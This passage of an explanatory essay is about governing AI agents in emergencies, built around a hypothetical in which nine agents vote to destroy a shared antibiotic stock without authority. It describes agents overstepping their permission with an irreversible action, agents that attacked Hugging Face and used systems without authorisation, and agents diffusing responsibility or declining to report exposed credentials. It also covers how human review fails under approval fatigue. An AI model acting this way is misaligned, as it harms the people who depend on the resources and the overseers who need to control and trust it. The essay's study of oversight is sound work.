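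Still, some of the questions would have exposed the flaw in the antibiotic vote. Even if stopping deliveries had justified a fast decision, destroying the stock needed its own justification, and the agents had none. They also already had the power to quarantine, which was enough for the night. An agent could answer all eight questions in seconds, so urgency is no excuse for skipping them. But it might not answer them honestly, since a model can write a plausible justification for almost anything.

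### Can rules restrain anyone in an emergency?

The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that this approach misunderstood emergencies. *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the line "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," meaning that the real ruler is the person who decides that normal rules no longer apply. Schmitt argued that lawmakers cannot list in advance every danger or every measure that might be necessary, so a constitution can at most specify who may act.

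Schmitt was right that no list of emergencies can be complete. The House's rule covers "natural disaster, attack, contagion, or similar calamity", and somebody has to decide what counts as similar. But a rule can restrain people without predicting the danger, by setting who takes part in the decision, how long a measure lasts and who may cancel it. Schmitt's later career is also a warning about doing without such limits, since he joined the Nazi party in 1933 and in 1934 defended Hitler's killings of political opponents.

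In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Oren Gross accepted that officials will sometimes need to break the law in an extreme emergency, but proposed that they admit it openly and submit to the public's judgement. The public, directly or through its representatives, could then ratify the act or let the courts punish it. Because officials cannot be sure of forgiveness, they have a reason to break the law only when the need is overwhelming. Gross wanted the law itself to stay unchanged, which keeps one exception from becoming a permanent power.

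Opponents doubt that officials will confess, especially when they can keep the act secret. A frightened majority may also be too quick to forgive harm to foreigners or an unpopular minority. The clinics would be in the same position as those groups if the hospitals alone ratified what the agents did. Gross's proposal also relies heavily on the threat of punishment, and it is unclear whether an agent would fear punishment at all.

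Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that laws do little to restrain a modern president in a crisis. Legislators and judges lack the information and speed to second-guess the executive, so they defer to it. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 was meant to end emergencies, but presidents have kept renewing the one declared over Iran in 1979 for decades. Posner and Vermeule think politics is the main restraint on presidents, because they need public support and want to be believed.

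Others reply that politics depends on law more than this account allows. Voters can punish a president only if elections take place on time, and journalists can criticise an emergency order only if they can find out about it. Posner and Vermeule's argument is even less reassuring for AI agents. Agents do not stand for election, so nothing would replace legal limits if these were as weak for agents as Posner and Vermeule claim they are for presidents.

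### What emergency clauses have done

About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, so researchers can compare their effects. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They had expected greater emergency powers to save lives. Basic rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that some governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

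*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2021) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. Democracies were 75% more likely to decline in years with a state of emergency than in years without one. The emergencies may not have caused the decline. A country in serious trouble is more likely both to declare an emergency and to lose its democracy anyway, and a leader who already plans to seize power may declare an emergency as a first step.

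Governments can also avoid a demanding procedure altogether. Germany dealt with the pandemic under its ordinary infection law, without invoking the Basic Law's emergency provisions. That may have been sensible, since those provisions were designed for war. But because governments can act this way, researchers who look only at declared emergencies miss much of what governments do in a crisis.

The evidence therefore supports making emergencies hard to declare, but gives little support to the idea that an emergency clause alone is enough to restrain a government. It is much less clear which of the other safeguards work, because countries that adopt strong ones also tend to have strong courts and parliaments.

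### The safeguards they share

Five safeguards recur in the four procedures, but only some of them appear in full in any one.

| Safeguard | US House | Germany | UN, 2020 | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules fixed in advance | Since 2005 | Since 1968 | Adopted once the pandemic had begun, but before use | In the constitution |
| Proof that members were sought | Two long calls and an official report | A vote finding that the Bundestag cannot act | Text sent to every state | Parliament summoned within five days |
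| Narrow purpose | Only after a catastrophe, but laws on almost anything | War only, with the constitution protected | Only when a meeting was impracticable | Urgent matters, with some subjects excluded |
| Expiry | The procedure ends, but its laws remain | Laws end within six months of the emergency | The procedure ended, but its decisions remained | 60 days |
| Ratification | None required | None required, but parliament can repeal | Assembly takes note | Required |

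Fixing the rules in advance matters because nobody yet knows whom they will favour. The members who adopted the House's rule did not know who would be stranded and who would be in the chamber. By contrast, agents that are online after an alarm know that a low quorum would give them control.

A record of attempts to contact missing members helps show whether they were absent or excluded. If the reserve's log recorded every attempt to reach the other fifty-one agents, an auditor could see whether they had failed to answer or had never been contacted. Reaching the twelve clinics would require a separate list of people to call, since calling every agent would still miss them.

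Expiry is a different safeguard from ratification. A German emergency law expires eventually, but until then it binds people without parliament's approval. An Italian decree lapses unless parliament approves it. When the harm can be reversed, ratification is the stronger protection because the absent body must decide, not just refrain from objecting. When the harm is permanent, protection depends more on limiting the power to a narrow purpose, so that the harmful action is never authorized.

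### Where the comparison breaks down

The shortest fixed period in any of these procedures is the House's second call, at just over 24 hours, while the nine agents took 30 seconds. Shrinking the House's four days to a few seconds would preserve its steps but defeat their purpose, because the waiting periods give people the time they need to travel, read and object. Agents could call the roll of all sixty members almost instantly, but contacting the hospitals and clinics those members represent would take as long as it does now.

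Legislatures also rarely face emergencies, while a busy group of agents might declare several in one night. A procedure that is tolerable once in a generation could become the normal way of deciding, much as Italy's decrees did. The reserve would have to monitor both how often its agents used emergency powers and whether each use followed the rules.

Legislators also have the advantage of being elected. Even the 22 House members in the earlier example would each have won an election, and voters could later remove them. An agent has only the permission its principal gave it, so ratification by the other fifty-one agents would not be equivalent to a vote in parliament. The hospitals and clinics would have to ratify the decision themselves or authorize people they had chosen to do it.

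In one respect, agents should be easier to restrain than governments. An army may still obey a president who ignores a legal limit, but an agent needs other software to carry out its commands. The warehouse's system could refuse to release stock for destruction without a pharmacist's approval, however urgent the agents considered it. This barrier would have to be secure, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also found ways to use systems without authorisation.

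## Can people review decisions made at machine speed?

If the warehouse released stock for destruction only with a pharmacist's approval, a pharmacist would have to be available to review each request. This would have been manageable on the night of the contamination warning, because the human on call usually answers in 25 minutes and a quarantine can last four hours without doing harm. But if each of the sixty agents escalated one decision every three hours, 20 requests would arrive every hour, day and night, and a pharmacist who needs six minutes for each could handle only ten an hour.

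### Review as a queue

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a framework for building legal and safety limits into the software that runs AI agents, treats human review as a queue. Escalations arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* an hour. There are *c* reviewers, and each can complete an average of *μ* reviews an hour. The average wait before a review begins, in hours, is:

*W* = *P* ÷ (*cμ* − *λ*)

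*P* is the probability that a new request finds every reviewer busy, and *cμ* − *λ* is the reviewers' spare capacity.

Suppose the reserve has three reviewers who each take an average of six minutes per request, so they can complete 30 reviews an hour. If 20 requests arrive each hour, the spare capacity is 10 and *P* is 44%, which gives an average wait of 0.044 hours, or about 2.7 minutes. If requests increase by 40% to 28 an hour, the spare capacity falls to 2 and *P* rises to 88%, so the average wait is about 26 minutes, almost ten times as long.

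| Reviewers | Escalations an hour | Share of capacity in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 47% | 46 seconds |
| 3 | 20 | 67% | 2.7 minutes |
| 3 | 25 | 83% | 8.4 minutes |
| 3 | 28 | 93% | 26 minutes |
| 4 | 28 | 70% | 2.1 minutes |
| 2 | 20 | 100% | No stable average |

If two reviewers can complete 20 reviews an hour and requests also average 20 an hour, the queue tends to keep growing. Requests arrive unevenly, so the reviewers sit idle when few come in and have no spare capacity to make up the lost time when many do.

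At 28 requests an hour, adding a fourth reviewer would cut the wait from 26 minutes to about two. Keeping three reviewers and halving the number of requests instead would cut it to 46 seconds. Besanson suggests telling agents in advance which actions will need review, so that they propose fewer of them, and argues that in an overloaded system this can help more than hiring more reviewers.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that most reviews are short and a few are long. Agents' requests are unlikely to be independent. If one contamination warning reached all sixty agents and each escalated it separately, three reviewers would need about two hours to clear the backlog. The reserve could avoid this by grouping requests about the same warning into one case.

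### When nobody can answer in time

Whether 26 minutes is too long depends on the action. Besanson compares the wait with the action's reversibility window, the time during which someone can still undo it at acceptable cost. A 26-minute wait is acceptable for a quarantine that is harmless for four hours. Destroying the stock can't be undone, so the review has to come first. If the agents quarantined the stock and then asked for permission to destroy it, the pharmacist would have most of the four hours to decide.

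In Besanson's worked example, a company's purchasing agent tries to place an order worth €50,000 or more. Software holds the order for up to ten minutes so that a manager can approve, reject or change it. If the manager changes the order, the software checks it again before sending it. If no manager answers in time, the software refuses the order.

The order in this example has not gone out, so there is nothing to undo. The ten minutes is how long the company has chosen to let it wait. Besanson also calls this limit a reversibility window. But the limit before an action depends on how long waiting is harmless, which can differ from how long the action can be undone afterwards.

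The framework requires the software to refuse any action that nobody can review in time. If the software approved such actions instead, they would go unreviewed when reviewers were busiest, and an agent could get a risky action approved by requesting it then.

Many requests can be refused even when the average review time is within the limit. With three reviewers and 20 requests an hour, the average review time, including the wait, is 8.7 minutes, within a ten-minute limit. But under the same assumptions, about a third of the requests would take longer than ten minutes if reviewers worked through all of them. At 28 requests an hour, about three-quarters would. The reserve should therefore track how many requests miss the limit, as well as the average wait that Besanson uses.

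Refusal, like a missed quorum, is safe only if doing nothing is safe. For an emergency such as a refrigeration failure, people have to approve the response in advance.

### What happens to the reviewers

The queueing formula counts the hundredth review of a shift the same as the first, but Reid and colleagues describe several ways a heavy load makes reviews worse. With automation bias, reviewers trust the system's output too much and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task, so they don't notice when the output is wrong. Decision fatigue from repeated requests makes them less careful until they approve by reflex. Eventually they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. Reviews can decline in these ways for a long time before a serious error gets through, so a lack of accidents is poor evidence that they are working.

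These concerns are older than AI agents. In a 1997 study that Reid and colleagues cite, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean relying too heavily on automation. They found that how well people monitor a machine depends partly on their workload and on how reliable and consistent the machine is. A pharmacist who has seen 500 correct recommendations, for example, has little reason to check the next one closely.

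Reviewing an agent's work is also harder than reviewing a single recommendation. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the reviewer has to judge each step as an expert, keep track of a plan with many steps, remember what the agent has already done and anticipate side effects, which current interfaces are not designed to support. The paper also warns of anchoring bias, in which people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. A message to the pharmacist that opened with the 7–2 vote for destruction could have this effect. It would be better to show the warning and the test results first, and reveal the vote after the pharmacist had given an opinion.

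Much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, which ask their users for permission many times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

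The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but most testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few requests, so a shorter queue would not have fixed that. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a pharmacist would. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

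What people are asked to approve may matter as much as how often they are asked. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests to take a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. They may read plans more carefully, or they may reject them for reasons unrelated to safety.

A request for a single action can also be nearly impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent acted without prompting the user, in some cases because users had switched prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

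Software workers interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when short of time. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. If the reserve relaxed its checks on an action because pharmacists had approved it a hundred times, it might be mistaking their fatigue for evidence that the action is safe.

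### How escalating more can protect less

Each unnecessary escalation uses some of the attention reviewers will need for a dangerous action. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, many chosen to be hard to classify. An automated guard gave each action a risk score and escalated those above a threshold. With a perfect reviewer, escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty, because the guard was poor at telling safe actions from dangerous ones and the simulation penalized a missed catastrophe 50 times as heavily as a false alarm.

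Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires. In one version, the reviewer judges the first 25 escalations perfectly. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
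|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every version of the simulation, escalating everything let more danger through than escalating about two-thirds of the actions. Turan's assumption that reviewers tire in this way made such a result likely, and nobody has yet fitted the assumed decline to data from real reviewers. The assumption that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes also conflicts with Anthropic's experiment. The simulation therefore shows that more escalation can be worse, but it doesn't support using 64% as a target for the reserve.

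Deciding which third to leave out is also hard. Turan had an AI model label the actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The cautious one labeled 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. A guard that matched one reviewer's view of risk would often seem wrong to another, so the hospitals and clinics would have to agree on which decisions to escalate before they could judge whether the agents were escalating the right ones.

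Companies that sell agents have reached similar conclusions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft, responding to a US government consultation, argued that people should review only the actions with greater impact or uncertainty. Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a central weakness.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They also recommend slipping requests with known errors into the queue to see how many the reviewers catch. For example, the reserve could occasionally send pharmacists a fake request to destroy a batch whose laboratory results were clean. If they approved it, the reserve would learn that their reviews offered little protection, without losing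 any medicine.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
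- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Human oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

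Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, and it sets no maximum review time or workload. Besanson argues that oversight can be effective only if reviewers are available when escalations arrive, so an organisation that cannot respond while an action can still be reversed is not meeting the substance of the article. This is one reading, and Besanson acknowledges that lawyers disagree about how to turn the Act's text into working rules. The requirement to stay aware of over-reliance may also achieve little alone, because a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still approve the fiftieth request without reading it.

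These duties do not apply yet. For most high-risk uses, they were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. Even after those dates, the article may not cover the antibiotic reserve, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not specifically mention managing a stock of medicine.

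### Circuit breakers

In some emergencies, people have chosen to let a machine act first. During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones index of US shares down by about 9%, and the index recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. A type of futures contract led the fall, and its price began to recover after the exchange's software stopped trading in it for five seconds. That was too short for anyone to study the market, but the pause interrupted the selling and let buyers return.

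US regulators and exchanges then introduced pauses for individual shares. Trading in a large company's shares now stops for five minutes if their price stays for 15 seconds at a limit, usually 5% above or below its recent average. Regulators and exchanges also tightened the older rules for the whole market, which the flash crash had not triggered. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 index now normally stops all trading for 15 minutes, as it did four times in March 2020, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

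The rules for pausing trading can also cause trouble. On August 24, 2015, trading paused nearly 1,300 times, and repeated pauses in some investment funds' shares made it hard to work out what the funds were worth. In January 2016, China abandoned a new market-wide circuit breaker after four trading days. Investors seemed to be rushing to sell before it halted trading.

Reid and colleagues consider market circuit breakers the standard model for halting a failure that spreads between agents, but note that a halt for agents would have to work across platforms run by different operators. No organization has brought those operators together to arrange one, and it is unclear whether an operator would be legally protected if it triggered a halt that interrupted everyone else. A halt would be easier to arrange for the antibiotic reserve, because its warehouse could pause deliveries to all sixty hospitals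 at once.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Large airliners carry equipment that detects nearby aircraft and warns of a possible collision. If two airliners come too close, their units exchange messages and select compatible manoeuvres, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. One crew hears an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within about five seconds. A pilot usually still flies the aircraft, but has no time to review the manoeuvres the units have selected.

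Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002 after one crew followed an air traffic controller instead of their collision-avoidance equipment. The controller, who was alone and covering two workstations, noticed the danger late and told a Russian airliner to descend. Moments later, the airliner's equipment told its crew to climb, but they continued to descend. The other aircraft, a cargo jet, was also descending, as its own equipment had instructed. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the equipment over a controller unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

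An overloaded person can therefore make a fast system less safe by intervening. The automated plan also depended on both crews following it, and one crew could not see that its own actions had undermined the other's manoeuvre.

Few people object to automated trading pauses or aircraft collision-avoidance systems, although passengers and most investors never personally approved them. Public authorities set or approved the rules beforehand, and each system has a narrow power that people can study and revise after an incident. A trading pause usually ends within minutes and doesn't change who owns which shares. There is no time to discuss an aircraft manoeuvre, but everyone on board both aircraft wants to avoid a collision.

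The vote to destroy the antibiotics had none of these features. An automatic four-hour quarantine would be much closer to a circuit breaker. The hospitals and clinics could agree on what triggers it, and a pharmacist could cancel it.

### Stopping an action and judging it

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI also worked on stopping agents faster. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

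The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. The OpenAI agents had used their message board for days before the attack. The nine agents at the reserve voted within 30 seconds of the warning, so even a halt ordered as the warning arrived might have come too late. Stopping a model's output also does not recall a command that another system has already received.

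A person can order a halt while knowing much less than a reviewer needs to know. A duty officer who sees a sudden burst of orders to destroy drug stock can reasonably stop the agents without first finding out whether the stock is contaminated. If it is, the officer can restart them. A pharmacist who approves the destruction has to be right about the contamination and about whether the clinics can manage without the drugs. A faster halt doesn't shorten that review, but it may keep the stock intact until the pharmacist has finished.

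This works only if stopping is safe. Two aircraft on a collision course cannot pause, and an agent halted while moving antibiotics between refrigerators could leave them in a warm corridor. Article 14 calls for a halt "in a safe state". For the reserve, somebody would have to define that state in advance for each kind of action the agents can take.

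## Who answers for the decision afterwards?

Suppose no halt comes in time, the warehouse destroys the antibiotics, and a laboratory later finds that nothing was wrong with them. A clinic that had to turn patients away asks who is responsible. Nine hospitals reply that their agents cast only one vote each, and the other fifty-one reply that theirs cast none. If none of them is responsible, there is a responsibility gap, a harmful outcome for which no individual decision-maker can be held responsible. According to *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), people also use the term for harm caused by machines that cannot be moral agents, and for cases in which a group is responsible but its members are not.

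### Three factories and three lakes

The way a group organises its choices can by itself create a gap in responsibility, as *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) shows with an example. Three factories must each dump one load of pollutant in a lake. Factory 1 can use lake A or B, factory 2 can use B or C, and factory 3 can use A or C. Two loads in one lake kill its fish, and the harm to avoid is fish dying in any lake. A factory is responsible for that harm if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did.

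If all three factories choose at once, none has such a strategy, so nobody is responsible when the fish die. Whatever factory 1 does, the other two might both choose lake C, and the same is true for each of the other factories.

Now suppose the factories choose in order and can see the earlier choices.

| Factory 1, then factory 2 | What factory 3 can do | Who is responsible if fish die |
|---|---|---|
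| A, then B | Save all the fish by choosing C | Factory 3 |
| A, then C | Nothing, since both its lakes already have a load | Nobody |
| B, then B | Nothing, since lake B already has two loads | Nobody |
| B, then C | Save all the fish by choosing A | Factory 3 |

Taking turns narrows the gap but leaves it open in two of the four rows. The gap closes if one company controls factories 2 and 3, because that company can always send the remaining loads to the two unused lakes. Putting factories 1 and 2 under one company does not close it, since factory 3 still chooses last and can spoil any plan.

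The vote on the antibiotics is an example of the gap. If one of the seven agents that voted for destruction had switched sides, destruction would still have won 6 to 3. Voting in turn would not have helped, because a single agent could have guaranteed that destruction was defeated only if four others had already voted against it, and only two agents voted against it. If the rules had let any one agent block destruction, every agent with that power would have been responsible for failing to use it.

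### Peer oversight

A decision process has peer *k*-oversight if at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome it can produce. One-oversight means there is no responsibility gap. With two-oversight, even if one agent was faulty or malicious, a second could have prevented the harm.

Mohsen and Naumov illustrate this with six factories that belong to one company and choose in order. Factories 4, 5 and 6 have the same choices of lake as factories 1, 2 and 3, and it now takes four loads to kill the fish in a lake. If a single AI agent controls all six factories, it can spread the loads evenly, so it is responsible whenever fish die, which is called one-oversight.

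The company then divides control among three agents, giving each one early factory and one late factory. After the first three loads, there are two possibilities:

- Each lake has one load. The last three factories can add at most two to any lake, so the fish are safe.
- One lake has two loads. Its fish die only if both of the remaining factories that can reach it use it. Different agents control those two factories and either could refuse, so both are responsible if the fish die.

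This gives two-oversight, but two agents could also provide it. If one controls factories 1 to 3 and the other factories 4 to 6, each can put one load in each lake. No lake then receives more than three loads, whatever the other agent does.

Mohsen and Naumov prove the general result that whenever some division of control achieves *k*-oversight, a division among just *k* agents does too. An efficient algorithm can find such a division or show that none exists. For example, no division of the original three factories achieves two-oversight.

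Sixty agents can therefore provide less oversight than two. If the warehouse destroyed stock only when an agent requested it and a pharmacist approved, either could prevent a wrongful destruction, and both would be responsible if one happened.

This notion of responsibility leaves out some familiar kinds of blame. If factory 1 chooses lake A and factory 2 then chooses C, factory 2 dooms the fish, but it doesn't count as responsible because it never had a strategy that was certain to save them. Under another definition, responsibility for "seeing to harm", the agent who removes the last chance of a good outcome is responsible. When agents act in turn, at most one agent can meet that definition.

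Mohsen and Naumov also imagine three agents who all vote at the same time to kill a cat. None could have saved it alone, and no single vote guaranteed its death, but most people would blame all three. Under a "best-effort" definition, all three are responsible because each could have voted to spare the cat, but it is unclear how to apply that definition to agents that act in turn.

Christian List's *Group Responsibility* (2019) discusses a test by which all seven agents would count as contributors, even though none was decisive. An agent contributed if its vote was a necessary part of some set of causes that was enough to produce the result. Five votes were enough to carry the decision, and each of the seven agents belongs to some set of five that would have fallen short without it.

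Mohsen and Naumov's definition also considers only what an agent could have done, not what it knew. A pharmacist who had no time to read a request counts as fully responsible for approving it. An organisation could therefore close the responsibility gap on paper by adding a tired person to take the blame.

### When each agent leaves it to another

Even when agents could prevent harm, each may assume that doing so is another agent's job. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams served business goals better but behaved less ethically. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why.

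In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching the required 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The program couldn't meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice.

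Some runs used a single agent, and others used a team in which a manager divided the task into eight parts and gave each to a different agent running on the same model. Averaged over five Anthropic models, the single agent's programs caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the teams' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the gap was 59 points.

An AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for all three behaviours, the gap shrank from 24 points to 4. They attribute this 84% reduction to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it.

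The same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, and that result was not statistically significant. The 84% figure also doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers assigned agents to teams at random but did not control which agents tested or fixed anything.

They tried several remedies. The table shows how much each raised the average safety score above that of an ordinary team, in percentage points.

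| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Safety lead only | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document only | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |

One of the eight agents was the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Before dividing up the work, the manager wrote a safety document that set out what the whole system had to achieve. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, so it probably helped by making each of them more cautious. Using the safety lead and the document together was the most reliable remedy.

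Group chat helped with only some models. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system was ineffective, as was requiring agents to report concerns to the manager.

All the models came from one company, so other models may respond differently. But an agent in the Hugging Face incident behaved similarly when it saw exposed credentials and concluded that reporting them was not its task. Agents learn to stay within their instructions, which is usually desirable. For the reserve, the results suggest that making one agent responsible for the whole stock, with the power to stop a shipment or a destruction order, would work better than reminding all sixty to be careful.

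### Could the group itself be responsible?

List thinks that treating a group as responsible in its own right can close some responsibility gaps. He gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the courts found no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm, and did not treat the company itself as responsible. Many legal systems now recognise some corporate liability, so a court can fine a company or make it pay compensation even when no employee is liable.

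Not every group can be held responsible for its decisions. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* requires an agent to have some representation of its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue them. A thermostat meets these conditions, but a crowd does not. Nor do people carrying furniture downstairs together, because their individual intentions explain everything they do. To be responsible, an agent must also be able to judge right and wrong and act on that judgement, have access to the relevant information, and have control over its choice. A company can meet these conditions through its procedures, such as an ethics committee whose rulings bind managers.

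A group can also reach a decision that none of its members supports. Suppose three agents vote separately on whether the warning is credible, whether it covers this batch, and whether quarantine would be inadequate. Each agent answers no to a different question. Each question still gets two yes votes, so software orders the stock destroyed, although every agent thought this was unjustified. List describes the same pattern among three judges in a contract case.

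The nine agents that voted on the antibiotics could act, because the warehouse carried out their decision, but they were more like people carrying furniture together than a company. They were a group only because they answered within 30 seconds, and a different nine might answer the next alarm. The group had no memory or goals of its own, and its members' votes explain what it did. Seven of them reasoned alike because they shared a model, but that didn't make the group organised.

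The reserve as a whole is a better candidate. It has a lasting purpose, rules, a warehouse and records of its stock. It would still need a procedure for judging whether its decisions are right, and information about everyone who depends on it, including the clinics.

### What liability would require

Even if the nine counted as a group agent, a clinic could not collect money from them. List, interviewed in *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), pointed out that a court can take a corporation's assets and asked what the equivalent would be for AI. The legal scholar Adrian McCullagh argues that AI systems cannot hold property or bear responsibility because they are not legal persons (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026). Switching off the nine agents would punish nobody, and their hospitals could start new copies the next morning.

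Liability must therefore fall on people or organisations. List assigns it to those who authorise, design or knowingly operate a system. Here, they include the hospitals, the founders whose rules let nine agents act for everyone, and the company that built the agents. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* places responsibility entirely on those who delegate to AI systems and those who design them. Against this kind of view, List argues that they may all have been careful, in which case their combined responsibility might fall short of the harm.

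Holding the whole reserve liable, rather than only the seven hospitals whose agents voted for destruction, would give all sixty hospitals a reason to improve the reserve's rules. If only the seven had to pay, every hospital would have a reason to keep its agent silent during the next alarm, making a quorum harder to reach.

The reserve would also need enough money to pay. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations, called A-corps, that would tie the actions of AI agents to responsible humans. Courts could make owners who underfunded an A-corp pay personally. List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems or their legal representatives are fit to bear responsibility, and suggests backing this with assets or insurance. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring moral AI asks too much of current technology. It adds that an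 agreement to transfer liability can fill the gap only if independent principles justify holding the group responsible.

List also considers strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for harm even if nobody was at fault. This would help the clinics most directly, since they would not have to find out which hospital or programmer made a mistake. It fills the gap in compensation but does not settle who deserves blame.

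The law is still unsettled. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check them. That case concerned one company's own product. Srinivasan (2026) argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent, although companies now combine agents from several providers. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but that experts doubt existing law covers rogue agents. Weil, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), and Rossini, in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026), both see gaps in current law, which Rossini considers especially serious for model developers.

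### What the clinics can ask for

To challenge a decision, a clinic first needs a record that lets it reconstruct how the decision was made. List supports an "ethical black box", which, like an aircraft's flight recorder, would continuously store what a system sensed and its relevant internal states. For the reserve, the record should also include each vote, the model behind it, and every attempt to reach someone. The agents should not be able to edit the record.

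The clinic also needs reasons for the decision, because giving reasons is part of what makes power legitimate. An agent can write a convincing explanation afterwards, so reasons it recorded before voting are better evidence of why it voted as it did. The people who wrote or approved the reserve's rules must also explain why the rules let nine agents destroy everyone's stock.

Next, the clinic needs a person with authority to change the result. Baronchelli's test is whether someone harmed can reach such a person. An official who can cancel an order or send replacement drugs the same day would meet it, but a complaints office that can only apologise would not. Finally, compensation should cover the clinic's costs and its patients' injuries, without a long search for the agent at fault.

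If the nine had quarantined the stock and done nothing more, these remedies could repair nearly everything. A pharmacist could review the record at 2:25 a.m. and lift or confirm the quarantine, and from then on the decision would rest on the pharmacist's authority. The quarantine would still have been unauthorised for its first 25 minutes, but that would have done the clinics little harm.

Destruction is different, even if the reserve pays in full. Compensating the clinics acknowledges that they were wronged, but it doesn't give the agents a right they lacked. Otherwise, any organisation rich enough to pay the damages could take the clinics' medicine whenever it liked. The hospitals couldn't supply that right by ratifying the decision either, because the clinics' patients bore much of the loss.

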